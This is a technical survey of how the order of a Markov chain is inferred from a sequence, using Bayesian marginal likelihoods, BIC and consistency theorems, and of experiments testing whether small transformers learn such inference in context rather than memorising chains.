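# Inferring the order of a Markov chain from context: a test of in-context learning in transformers

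## Markov chains, their order, and learning from the prompt

A Markov chain is a random process that produces symbols one after another, with probabilities for the next symbol that depend only on the last few. How many of them count is the order of the chain. Someone who sees only the output has to work out the order, and this is harder than it sounds. Take these twelve binary symbols:

0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1

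The same data give different estimates of the probability that the next symbol is a 1, depending on how far back one looks. The last symbol is a 1, and three of the six earlier 1s were followed by another 1, so one estimate is 1/2. The last two symbols are 0 1. That pair occurred three times before and was followed by a 1 twice, which gives 2/3. The last three symbols, 1 0 1, occurred once before and were followed by a 0, which gives an estimate of 0.

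Since 2024, several groups have trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on sequences from many random Markov chains. They don't label the sequences with the order of the chain that produced them, and then they check whether the network's predictions fit the right order.

### The transition table

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) define a Markov chain of order k over a vocabulary of V symbols. Each possible run of k symbols has its own probability distribution over the next symbol. The chain draws each new symbol from the distribution for the last k symbols, which are called the history. Given the history, older symbols don't affect the draw.

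The table therefore has V^k rows of V entries. Each row sums to one, which leaves V^k × (V − 1) free numbers. With three symbols, that makes 6 free numbers at order 1, 18 at order 2 and 54 at order 3. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) describes the same growth with a weather model of sunny, cloudy and rainy days, where the three states become nine two-day states if tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's as well as today's.

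An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive symbols. An n-gram model predicts the last symbol from the n − 1 before it, so it corresponds to a Markov chain of order n − 1. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the task of learning random Markov chains from the prompt, uses the terms this way.

| Order of the chain | Rows if V = 2 | Rows if V = 3 | Matching statistics |
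|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | unigram |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | bigram |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | trigram |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | tetragram |

(Usage in the papers wobbles a little. D'Angelo and colleagues write "k-gram" for a match on k symbols of history, which in the table above belongs to the (k+1)-grams.)

Andrei Markov's own example was a binary sequence too. In 1913 he took the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and marked each one as a vowel or a consonant. Hayes gives his counts: 8,638 vowels, 11,362 consonants, 1,104 pairs of vowels and 3,827 pairs of consonants. A vowel thus comes after a vowel about 13% of the time and after a consonant about 66% of the time. Markov also measured how much the second letter back adds. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, reports his two coefficients, −0.027 for vowels and −0.309 for consonants, each a change in probability as a share of the largest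 change possible. Together with the pair counts they yield both tables:

| Last two letters | Chance of a vowel, order 1 | Chance of a vowel, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| vowel, vowel | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| consonant, vowel | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| vowel, consonant | 0.663 | 0.559 |
| consonant, consonant | 0.663 | 0.868 |

The older letter matters a lot after a consonant but hardly at all after a vowel, so an order-1 chain describes the poem's letters poorly. We can't tell from these numbers whether order 2 is enough, because the third letter back might matter too.

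### Every low-order chain is also a high-order chain

The middle column of that last table is a valid order-2 table whose entries are equal wherever the last letter is the same. Any Markov chain can be written as a higher-order chain in this way. Suppose an order-1 chain on 0 and 1 produces a 1 with probability 3/4 after a 0 and 2/5 after a 1. Written as an order-3 chain, it has a table of eight rows, with 3/4 in the four rows whose history ends in 0 and 2/5 in the four whose history ends in 1. Both tables assign the same probability to every continuation. Order-1 chains are therefore the order-3 chains whose rows do not vary with the two older symbols.

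It follows that the best order-3 table always fits a sequence at least as well as the best order-1 table, provided both have to account for the same symbols. Nearly always it fits better, because the extra rows can absorb accidents. In the twelve symbols above, nine have three predecessors. If one picks the best table of each order after the fact, these are the probabilities it assigns to the nine:

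| Order | Probability of the nine symbols under the best table |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 1 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.0055 |
| 3 | 0.25 |

Order 3 appears to fit about seventy times better than order 1, partly because five of its eight histories occur exactly once among the nine transitions, and the best table assigns probability 1 to whatever followed each of them. A fair coin could have produced the whole sequence (any particular run of nine flips has probability 1/512, or about 0.002).

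So goodness of fit alone can never favour the lower order, which can at best fit as well as the higher one. To study this ambiguity, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on chains of two different orders at once in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. If a network predicts from bigrams when the true order is 1 and from tetragrams when it is 3, something besides goodness of fit must separate the two cases. The central question in this line of work is what that could be and whether a transformer really has it.

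Always using the highest order leaves a predictor with fewer observations per row. If the histories are roughly equally common, a binary prompt of 200 symbols gives about 100 observations for each order-1 row and about 25 for each order-3 row. With three symbols, an order-3 row gets about seven. Estimates from so few observations are noisy, and when the true order is 1, the longer histories add no information about the next symbol beyond what the last symbol gives.

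### Two places to learn

A transformer of this kind learns by next-token prediction. A token is the unit of text a model works with, and here each symbol is one token. The network receives the prompt, the whole sequence so far, and outputs a probability for every possible next symbol. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Training adjusts the weights, the network's stored numbers, to reduce the average loss.

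Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe such a network as keeping a list of numbers for each position. The list initially represents the symbol at that position, each layer adds to its numbers, and a final step turns the result into predictions. A standard layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a second part that processes each position separately. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted average of the information from those positions to the current position's numbers.

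Without any attention layers, a transformer can base its prediction only on the current symbol. Elhage and colleagues point out that it can at best approximate the bigram statistics of its training data, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The network learns these statistics in its weights during training, and they stay the same for every prompt.

Bigrams stored in the weights don't help when every sequence comes from a freshly drawn chain, because each sequence has a new transition table. As Feder and Urbanke (2026) stress in *Learning Source Structure*, training can then teach only what the sequences have in common. The network has to infer the particular table from the prompt. This is called in-context learning, in which the network adapts its predictions to the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction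 Heads* that people also use the phrase more narrowly, for picking up a task from a few worked examples, whereas work on Markov chains is about the other sense they describe, the general fall in loss as a prompt gets longer.

Order 0, where each symbol is an independent coin flip, is the simplest case for separating what a transformer learns in training from what it learns from the prompt. Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on coins that give a 1 with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then tested both on the same flips of coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower. The exact difference between the two ideal predictors is 2.290 bits. The networks had learned the distribution of biases in training and inferred the bias of the coin being flipped from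 the prompt.

A network trained on few enough chains could memorise them instead of learning from the prompt. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found thresholds in both network size and training-set size above which a transformer estimates the transition probabilities from the prompt. Drawing a new chain for every training sequence removes most of the advantage of memorising.

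### Drawing random chains and comparing predictions

Drawing a random chain means drawing its rows at random, usually from a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples are lists of probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter per symbol. When all parameters are 1, every possible row is equally likely, so with two symbols the chance of a 1 is uniform between 0 and 1. Parameters well below 1 favour rows that put nearly all the probability on one symbol, and large equal parameters favour nearly even rows. This distribution is the experiment's Dirichlet prior, called a prior because it describes the rows before anyone has seen the sequence.

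In the basic set-up each row is drawn independently, so what follows one history carries no information about what follows another. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain, with a table in which certain rows are equal. An order-3 table drawn row by row will practically never have those equal rows, although some draws come close.

Two predictions for the same symbol also need a measure of distance. The usual one is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), here in bits:

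D(P‖Q) = sum over symbols x of P(x) × log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the chain's true row P gives a 1 with probability 3/4 and a model's prediction Q gives it probability 1/2. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) = 0.439 − 0.25, or about 0.19 bits. This is the average extra loss per symbol from predicting with Q when P is the true distribution, and it is zero only when the two are equal. By comparison, Feder and Urbanke's largest networks come within 0.01 bits per symbol of the best possible prediction.

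The order of the two arguments matters, and swapping P and Q in the example changes the answer to about 0.21. The divergence of a prediction from the truth is infinite if the prediction gives zero probability to a symbol that can occur. The three-symbol count at the very beginning gave a 1 zero probability, so its divergence is infinite if the true probability of a 1 is above zero.

### The original induction head

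Researchers first looked for the mechanism of in-context learning in language models, and Elhage and colleagues found it in small transformers with two layers of attention. They called it an induction head. Suppose the prompt contains a symbol A followed by B, and A later appears again. A head in the first layer has already copied into each position the identity of the symbol before it, so the position of B records that A came before. A head in the second layer matches the current symbol, A, against these records, attends to the position of B, and copies B into the prediction. If there is no match, the head attends to a fixed symbol at the beginning of the sequence and has almost no effect. The circuit needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. It works regardless of which symbols A and B are, which Elhage and colleagues confirmed on random tokens repeated three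 times, where no stored statistics could have helped.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models.

This circuit is only part of what predicting a Markov chain requires. If A was followed by B six times and by C four times, the right prediction is a frequency, so a head has to average over all the matches rather than copy one. Matching on a single symbol also limits the circuit to chains of order 1 at most. Elhage and colleagues noticed two-layer models with a head that attended slightly further back than the previous token, presumably to match longer runs.

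### Why not use text

For real text, both the order and the best possible prediction are unknown. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four language models predict English as the preceding passage grows. A model's average loss is only an upper bound on how unpredictable the text is, because a better model might exist. Claude Shannon estimated the same quantity with human guessers and interpreted his results as levelling off at around 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters.

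The fall in loss could mean that English has an enormous order, but it could also have another cause. Scheibner and colleagues discuss the possibility that each text has some hidden property, constant from beginning to end, that can be inferred more exactly from a longer passage. Random Markov chains behave this way. Their order stays at k, but loss keeps falling long after the first k symbols because the prompt reveals more and more of the transition table.

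With a synthetic chain, the experimenter can tell these two things apart because they set the order themselves. They also know the prior over tables, so they can calculate the best possible prediction for any prompt.

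## Working out the order from a sequence: what an ideal predictor does

If the order is known, the best prediction only requires counting. The same counts show how plausible each order is, so a predictor that doesn't know the order can make a prediction for each candidate order and average them, weighted by plausibility.

### Prediction when the order is known

Suppose the chain has two symbols and a known order, and look at a single history. Its row contains one unknown number, the chance p that a 1 comes next. The Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to 1 makes every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Say a 1 has followed this history a times and a 0 has followed it b times. A chain with a particular p produces those outcomes with probability p^a × (1 − p)^b, and the average of this over all p from 0 to 1 is

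a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

The chance of another 1 is the same average with one more 1 included, divided by the average without it. Most terms cancel, leaving (a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

With V symbols the same steps give

P(next symbol is v) = (n(v) + 1) / (n + V)

where n(v) is the number of times v has followed the history and n is the sum of these counts. This is add-one smoothing. For chains of order 1, Edelman and colleagues derive it as the best estimate under the uniform prior. A Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to some other number α leads to (n(v) + α) / (n + Vα).

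Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler (2007), in *Inferring Markov Chains*, rewrite the rule as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior mean. Under the uniform prior, that mean is 1/V, with weight V / (n + V). With two symbols, the prior and the data have equal weight after two observations, and the data have 98% of the weight after 98.

In the twelve symbols 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1, the add-one estimate for the chance of a 1 after 1 0 1 is 1/3, where the raw count gave 0. Add-one estimates are never zero, so their KL divergence from the truth is never infinite.

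### The probability of the whole sequence under one order

The marginal likelihood of an order is the probability of the sequence averaged over all chains of that order. It equals the product of the probabilities that the add-one rule gives each symbol in the sequence, given the symbols before it.

Under order 1, the probability of each of the last nine of the twelve symbols depends on the symbol before it. The symbols that followed a 0 were 1, 0, 1, 1. The add-one rule gave them probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5 as they arrived, which multiply to 1/20. The symbols that followed a 1 were 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, with probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which multiply to 1/60. The marginal likelihood of order 1 is 1/20 × 1/60 = 1/1200.

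Shuffling the outcomes within a row doesn't change its product, since the numerators count up separately for each symbol and the denominators count up from V. Each history therefore contributes a factor that depends only on its counts:

(V − 1)! × n(v₁)! × n(v₂)! × … / (n + V − 1)!

The marginal likelihood is the product of these factors over all histories. A history that never occurs contributes a factor of 1.

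The best order-3 table, chosen after seeing the whole sequence, fitted these nine symbols about seventy times better than the best order-1 table. The marginal likelihood of order 3 is 1/576, only about twice that of order 1. The advantage is smaller because the marginal likelihood is computed by predicting each symbol from only the earlier symbols that followed the same history. Seven different histories occur at order 3, and the first time each one occurs, the add-one rule has no counts to use and gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2.

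This is how a preference for lower orders can arise without an explicit penalty for complexity. Strelioff and colleagues describe it as an Occam's razor built into Bayesian model comparison, which applies even when all orders start out equally likely.

### The posterior over orders and the Bayes mixture

Bayes' rule turns marginal likelihoods into probabilities for the orders themselves. Multiply each marginal likelihood by the prior probability of that order, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one. If all orders are equally likely beforehand, the prior cancels. For the nine symbols and orders 0 to 3, with next-symbol predictions from the same nine transitions, this gives:

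| Order | Marginal likelihood | Posterior | Predicted chance of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1260 | 0.20 | 6/11 |
| 1 | 1/1200 | 0.21 | 3/7 |
| 2 | 1/1728 | 0.15 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/576 | 0.44 | 1/3 |

The Bayes mixture weights each order's prediction by its posterior probability:

P(next symbol is v) = sum over orders k of P(k | sequence) × P(next symbol is v | sequence, k)

Here it gives a 1 a probability of about 0.42. No order has been selected, and with evidence this weak, selecting one would throw information away. (An algorithm called context-tree weighting extends the averaging to chains in which some histories are longer than others.)

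The mixture is ideal in the sense that no other predictor has a lower average loss when the order is drawn from the prior over orders and the table is then drawn from the Dirichlet prior. Another predictor may do better on an individual sequence. But if the mixture averages over two equally likely orders, its total loss exceeds that of the better order by at most one bit, however long the sequence. This is because the probability it assigns to the whole sequence is the average of the two marginal likelihoods, which is at least half the larger one.

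The prior over orders can matter a lot when the sequence is short. Strelioff and colleagues also try a prior proportional to e^(−number of free parameters). Binary chains of orders 0 to 3 have 1, 2, 4 and 8 free parameters. With this prior, the posterior of order 3 in the table drops from 0.44 to about 0.001, and order 0 gets 0.70. They call such an explicit penalty very cautious, since the marginal likelihood already favours smaller models. In experiments with synthetic chains, the proportions of the different orders in the training data fix the prior.

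### Two sequences of 34 symbols

Longer sequences can give much clearer answers, but how clear depends on which order is the right one. Compare these two:

A: 0011 eight times, then 00

B: 00010111 four times, then 00

Suppose the order is either 1 or 2, with equal prior probability. Order 2 needs two preceding symbols, so we should compare the two orders on the last 32 symbols of each sequence, which give the following counts.

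| History | A: times 0 / 1 came next | Factor | B: times 0 / 1 came next | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 8 | 1/218,790 | 8 / 8 | 1/218,790 |
| 1 | 8 / 8 | 1/218,790 | 8 / 8 | 1/218,790 |
| 0 0 | 0 / 8 | 1/9 | 4 / 4 | 1/630 |
| 0 1 | 0 / 8 | 1/9 | 4 / 4 | 1/630 |
| 1 0 | 8 / 0 | 1/9 | 4 / 4 | 1/630 |
| 1 1 | 8 / 0 | 1/9 | 4 / 4 | 1/630 |

The factors come from the formula above. For eight 0s and eight 1s, it gives 8! × 8! / 17! = 1/218,790. For eight of one symbol and none of the other, it gives 8! / 9! = 1/9. For four of each, it gives 4! × 4! / 9! = 1/630.

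The order-1 counts are identical in the two sequences, so both have the same probability under order 1, 1/218,790², or about 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Under order 2, A has a probability of 1/9⁴ = 1/6561. A is therefore 218,790² / 6561, or about 7.3 million, times as probable under order 2 as under order 1.

For B, order 2 gives 1/630⁴, or about 6.3 × 10⁻¹². The data now favour order 1, but only by 630⁴ / 218,790², or about 3.3 to 1. The posterior probability of order 1 is 77%. After 32 symbols, the ideal predictor still gives order 2 nearly a quarter of the weight, even though the second symbol back carries no information in B.

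B ends in 0 0, and a 1 follows with probability 1/2 under both orders, so the choice of order doesn't affect the next prediction. An observer who saw only this prediction couldn't tell which order had produced it. In A, order 1 gives 1/2 and order 2 gives 9/10, and the mixture is practically equal to 9/10.

Every run of three symbols in B determines the next one, so an order-3 chain can predict it perfectly. If we add order 3 to the comparison, we have to judge all three orders on the last 31 symbols, because order 3 needs three predecessors. Seven histories then occur four times each and one occurs three times, always with the same continuation, so the marginal likelihood of order 3 is 1/5⁷ × 1/4 = 1/312,500. That is about 72,000 times the marginal likelihood of order 1. The predicted probability of a 0 also rises from 1/2 to 4/5. The earlier preference for order 1 therefore held only between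 the two orders being compared. Both predicted B worse than a fair coin, with total losses of 35.5 and 37.2 bits over 32 symbols, compared with 32 bits for the coin.

If order 3 is added to the list for A, it has the same marginal likelihood as order 2 and makes the same predictions. This is because the sequence visits only four of the eight order-3 histories, and these have exactly the same counts as the four order-2 histories. Bayesian inference penalises extra rows only if the sequence visits them and the same probabilities have to be estimated separately for each. If the sequence never visits them, only the prior can favour the lower order.

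### Why the evidence is lopsided

The odds for A and B differ so much because the two kinds of evidence grow at different rates. Repeating the same patterns for longer gives these odds:

| Symbols judged | A: odds for order 2 over order 1 | B: odds for order 1 over order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.3 million to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 64 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 128 | 1.2 × 10³⁴ to 1 | 10.9 to 1 |

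In A, order 1 loses about one bit on every symbol because it predicts an even chance where the outcome is certain, so the logarithm of the odds for order 2 grows in proportion to length. In B, both orders fit equally well once learned, but order 2 loses more along the way because it has to learn four rows instead of two. Most of this extra loss comes early, because each observation refines a row by less than the one before, and the total grows with the logarithm of the length. The odds for order 1 therefore roughly double when the sequence doubles in length.

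Order 2 fits B exactly as well as order 1 does because B's counts are perfectly balanced. In a sequence from a random order-1 chain, order 2 would nearly always fit slightly better by chance. According to standard theory, this raises its log-likelihood on average by half a natural-log unit per unneeded free parameter. The gain doesn't grow with sequence length, so it can delay the preference for order 1 but can't reverse it in the long run.

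When a chain needs a higher order, the evidence for it accumulates at a rate equal to the KL divergence per symbol from the true row to the best lower-order prediction, averaged over histories. In A, this rate is one bit per symbol. For the vowels and consonants of *Eugene Onegin*, Markov's figures imply about 0.043 bits per letter for order 2 over order 1. Order 2 has two extra rows, which add a penalty of roughly log₂ T bits after T letters, so its gain in fit should match the penalty after about 170 letters. By 20,000 letters, the gain is about 865 bits and the penalty about 14.

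Deora and colleagues use this argument to explain what their transformers do. They write the gain as cT and call c a universal constant, but no single positive value of c can hold for every chain, because an order-2 table can be arbitrarily close to an order-1 table. If the two are very close, even an ideal predictor will keep favouring order 1 for a long time, though its predictions will be only slightly worse as a result.

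### The BIC approximation

The trade-off between fit and cost has a well-known shorthand, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978. For a chain of order s and a sequence of T symbols it says

log(marginal likelihood) ≈ log(probability under the best order-s table) − [V^s × (V − 1) / 2] × log T

The first term increases with fit, and the second subtracts half of log T for each free number in the table. The estimated order is the candidate with the largest right-hand side.

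On B, the best tables of orders 1 and 2 both give every symbol a probability of 1/2, so the first terms of BIC are equal. Order 2 has two more free parameters than order 1, so its penalty is larger by log T. With T = 32, BIC therefore gives odds of 32 to 1 for order 1, whereas the exact odds are 3.3 to 1.

The main problem is the log T, which treats each free number as if all 32 symbols were used to estimate it, although each history occurs only eight times at order 2. If we replace T by the number of visits to each row, 8 at order 2 and 16 at order 1, the odds are 4 to 1, which is close. Csiszár and Shields (1999) make the same correction in general form in *Consistency of the BIC order estimator*. They show that the penalty for order k is at most about [V^k × (V − 1) / 2] × log(T / V^k), plus a constant times V^k, and that BIC therefore overstates it substantially when both the order and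 the length are large.

The rest of the error comes from terms that BIC leaves out because they don't grow with T. These terms don't shrink either, so if B went on forever, BIC's odds would settle at about 12.6 times the exact odds. BIC approximates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood well, since a constant error eventually becomes small relative to log T, but it is much less accurate for the posterior weights, which depend on the odds themselves.

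BIC's error can also favour the higher order. On A, BIC gives odds of 134 million to 1 for order 2, about 18 times too high, because the order-2 rows are deterministic. Under the uniform prior, the exact penalty for a deterministic row is about log n, twice BIC's usual penalty. When order 3 is also a candidate, the error again favours the lower order. BIC penalises order 3 for all eight rows, including the four that never occur, so it prefers order 2 by 961 to 1, although the exact odds are even.

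The difference is large for the prompts that researchers give to transformers. With three symbols and 300 observations, BIC penalizes order 3 by about 137 natural-log units more than order 1. Using the average number of visits per row instead of the total length reduces this extra penalty to about 51. A predictor that followed BIC would therefore switch to the higher order much later than the Bayes mixture, and anyone who treated BIC as the ideal could wrongly conclude that a correct predictor switches too early. The exact marginal likelihood is easy to compute for these chains, so there is little reason to test a network against the approximation.

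### Order estimation in statistics

Statisticians were estimating Markov order long before transformers, and much of their theory concerns whether a method eventually finds the right order. A method is strongly consistent if, with probability one, its estimate equals the true order from some sequence length onwards. According to *Two new Markov order estimators*, Schwarz proved consistency for independent observations from certain standard families and a limited number of models, and Lorenzo Finesso later extended the result to Markov chains. Csiszár and Shields then removed the limit on the number of candidate orders, announcing the result in 1999 and publishing the full proof in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator* (2000).

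The same two papers also show that the Bayesian method that BIC approximates is not consistent if the list of orders has no upper limit. When the data are fair coin flips, whose true order is 0, the order with the highest posterior grows without bound as the sequence gets longer. Csiszár and Shields prove this for Dirichlet parameters of 1/2, but add-one counts show how it can happen.

Suppose 1,000 fair flips give 500 of each symbol. An order-0 model has to estimate the coin's bias from the flips, so its marginal likelihood is about 25 times smaller than the true probability, 1/2^1000. An order-30 model, given 30 earlier flips to supply the first history, has over a billion possible histories, and probably none of them occurs twice in 1,000 flips. It then predicts 1/2 for every flip and assigns the sequence exactly the true probability, without having learned anything about the coin. The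 factor by which order 0 falls short grows like the square root of the sequence length, while the order needed to avoid repeats grows only like the logarithm of the length. A prior over orders that falls as slowly as 1/k² therefore penalizes high orders too little to offset this shortfall in long sequences.

BIC avoids the trap because it penalises order 30 for all its billion rows, whether or not the sequence visits them. Counting the unvisited rows is also the error that makes BIC inaccurate on B.

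Fair coins are an exception. Csiszár and Shields cite a theorem by Andrew Barron that the Bayesian estimate is eventually correct for almost every choice of transition probabilities. *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013) reports that capping the orders restores consistency, even if the cap grows with the sequence length n, as long as it grows more slowly than log n. Experiments on transformers use short fixed lists of orders, so their ideal predictor is consistent.

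A penalty much smaller than BIC's can still lead to the correct order as the sequence grows. *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation* (2009) proves that a penalty proportional to log log n is enough, provided the candidate orders stay below a suitable multiple of log n. As of 2013, nobody knew whether a penalty smaller than BIC's would be enough without a limit on the candidate orders.

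These theorems apply in the limit of infinite data, so we can conclude little from them about sequences of a few hundred symbols. *Non Asymptotic Performance of Some Markov Chains Order Estimators* (2012) notes that BIC does not perform very well on relatively small samples, and that larger alphabets and higher orders require more data.

Strelioff and colleagues studied the exact Bayesian calculation for sequences of 100 or more symbols. They used each source's expected counts instead of counts from individual sequences, so their results leave out random variation between sequences. Their simplest source is a binary chain of order 1 that never produces two 0s in a row. With equal prior probability on orders 1 to 4, the posterior concentrated on order 1 given any reasonable amount of data, though at around 100 symbols there was still some risk of choosing too high an order. Because the pair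 0 0 never occurs, order 2 adds only one row to estimate, and the evidence against order 2 builds slowly.

They also tried the even process, a source with no finite order that produces 1s only in blocks of even length. There may be two, four or forty 1s between two 0s. To know whether another 1 has to follow, a predictor must know whether the current block has an odd or even number of 1s so far, and no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell.

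No order on the list is correct for such a source, and the posterior moves to higher orders as the data grow. For the even process, it put more probability on even orders than on odd ones during this shift, which is a clue to the hidden structure. With the most data, order 4, the highest available, had most of the probability, but four symbols of history are still far too few. The even process has an unavoidable loss of 2/3 of a bit per symbol, and chains of orders 1 to 6 didn't come close to it. Strelioff and colleagues found that getting close takes an order of about 10 or more.

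A second source without a finite order showed the same steady rise but no preference for even orders, and it took more data for the higher orders to become the most probable. A high posterior for the highest order on the list can therefore mean either that the order is correct or only that it fits better than the other wrong orders listed. Low orders and fairly short sequences were enough to come close to the second source's unavoidable loss of about 0.68 bits per symbol, so a predictor with the wrong order may still predict almost as well as possible.

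## Designing the training data

A network can predict a Markov chain well without inferring its order. It may have memorized the chain's transition probabilities during training, or it may have been trained only on chains of one order. The experimenter has to design the training sequences to rule out both possibilities.

### One chain, a pool of chains, or a new chain every time

The simplest design uses one chain throughout. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, trained one-layer transformers on binary sequences of 1,024 symbols, all from the same order-1 chain. In one experiment, the chain moved from 0 to 1 with probability 0.2 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.3. The network learned the correct probabilities. Attention contributed only about 1% of the attention layer's output, and the rest was information about the current symbol. The network didn't need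 earlier symbols because its weights already stored the transition probabilities.

When they changed the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.8, training got stuck, and the network gave a 1 the probability 0.38, the overall frequency of 1s, whatever the current symbol was. This happened only if the network used the same weights to represent input symbols and to predict the next symbol, a common way of saving parameters. Both outcomes concern what ends up in the weights, so we learn little from them about in-context learning.

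At the other extreme, every training sequence comes from a new chain. In between, the experimenter draws a pool of chains before training and reuses them. A network can then succeed by recognising the chain from the prompt and predicting from a stored table (retrieval), or by counting transitions in the prompt as the add-one rule does (estimation).

Retrieval works with much shorter prompts. Suppose the pool holds 94 order-1 chains over ten symbols, with rows drawn from the uniform Dirichlet prior. Each symbol provides on average about 1.3 bits of evidence against any particular wrong chain, and identifying one chain out of 94 takes 6.6 bits. Forty symbols are nearly always enough, even when the sequence is less informative than average. At that length, an estimator has only about four observations for each of the ten histories.

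This shortcut would undermine a study of order, because if the pool contained chains of several orders, a network that recognised the chain would get its order without having to infer it separately.

### How large a pool has to be

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on pools of different sizes. Their chains had order 1 and ten symbols. They compared the predictions with four reference predictors, which used either retrieval or estimation and relied on either single-symbol frequencies or bigrams. Every network began by estimating single-symbol frequencies, and what came next depended on the pool:

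| Chains in the pool | What the network did next |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Moved to retrieval |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Moved to bigram estimation, then eventually to retrieval |
| More than about 7,000 | Moved to bigram estimation and stayed there |

They explain the lower threshold as a race between two circuits. If the network learns to recognise chains first, the estimation circuit gets too little training signal to form. Slowing down the estimation circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. With 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some of the 64 runs developed estimation early, and others still hadn't developed it after 50,000 training steps.

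The upper threshold is less certain, because nobody can train a network forever to check that it never memorises. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks kept estimating before they began to memorise, and extrapolated to the pool size at which that time would become infinite. An estimate based on the share of chains that networks had memorised gave a similar figure. In the middle range, whether a network estimates depends on when training stops.

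Lepage and colleagues varied both the size of the network and the number of chains in the pool, from 1 to 10,000, using 30 symbols and sequences of length 1,000. Networks trained on small pools memorised them, especially if the networks were large. With large pools, small networks, up to a width of 32 (the number of values kept for each position), neither memorised the tables nor learned a general method. Only large networks trained on large pools learned to estimate, and the change was sudden.

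They also found that they could use a single chain if they relabelled its symbols at random for every sequence. This worked about as well as drawing a new chain each time. Thirty symbols allow 30! relabellings, or about 2.7 × 10³², which is far too many to store. The method would be useless for the small alphabets common in work on higher-order chains, since two symbols have only two labellings and three have six.

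### Chains per pool and sequences per chain

A larger pool usually also means fewer training sequences per chain. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tried to separate the two. Three common chains supplied 90% of their training sequences, and a pool of up to 1,024 rare chains shared the other 10%. All the chains had order 1 and six symbols, and each sequence was 192 symbols long.

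They scored each network by the logarithm of the ratio of its KL divergence from ideal retrieval to its KL divergence from ideal estimation. A negative score means that the network was closer to retrieval. The score changed sign at about 150 rare chains for their standard width of 128, at about 32 for a width of 32, and at nearly 400 for a width of 512. Yan and colleagues note that the effect of pool size agrees with earlier experiments by Park, Lubana and Tanaka (2025) in *Competition dynamics shape algorithmic phases of in-context learning*.

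The researchers then enlarged the pool while keeping the number of sequences per rare chain constant, at what works out to about 6,000. The networks kept using retrieval with up to 256 rare chains, the largest pool for which that number could be kept constant. The researchers conclude that networks switch away from retrieval because they have less data per chain, not because there are more chains.

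That is slightly too strong. In another run, 1,024 rare chains supplied 80% of the sequences, or about 3,000 sequences per chain, and the score was +1.75, clearly on the estimation side. In the original series, a pool of 128 rare chains also had 3,000 sequences per chain, but the network was still barely on the retrieval side. So with equal data per chain, the larger pool favoured estimation, although the comparison isn't clean because the common chains also had a much smaller share in the run with 1,024.

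One network can both memorise chains and estimate them from the prompt. Yan and colleagues took networks trained with large pools and suppressed the part of their internal signal that distinguishes the three common chains. On those chains, the resulting loss was 132% of what the networks had gained from reading the prompt, compared with only 13% on chains they had never seen. Suppressing a different part of the signal removed 2% of the gain on the common chains and nearly 100% on the unseen ones. Researchers could therefore miss a network's ability to estimate if they test it only on the training chains, or its memorising if they use only new ones.

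### One order or several

If all training chains have order 2, the ideal predictor treats every sequence as order 2. Given a sequence from an order-1 chain, it still counts separately what follows each pair of symbols. This is correct under its prior, in which order-1 chains almost never occur. A network trained this way can show whether transformers learn to count what follows each pair, but inferring the order would not improve its predictions during training. To make inferring the order useful, the training data must mix chains of different orders, as in the work of Deora and colleagues.

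The proportions of the orders then act as the prior. They matter most for low-order sequences, where the evidence builds slowly. Sequence B in the previous section favoured order 1 over order 2 by 3.3 to 1 after 32 symbols, so with equal proportions order 1 had a posterior probability of 77%. If nine out of ten training sequences had order 2, this probability would be 27% after 32 symbols and 55% after 128. For sequence A, the evidence favoured order 2 by 7.3 million to 1, so even if nine out of ten training sequences had order 1, the odds for order 2 would still be about 800,000 to 1.

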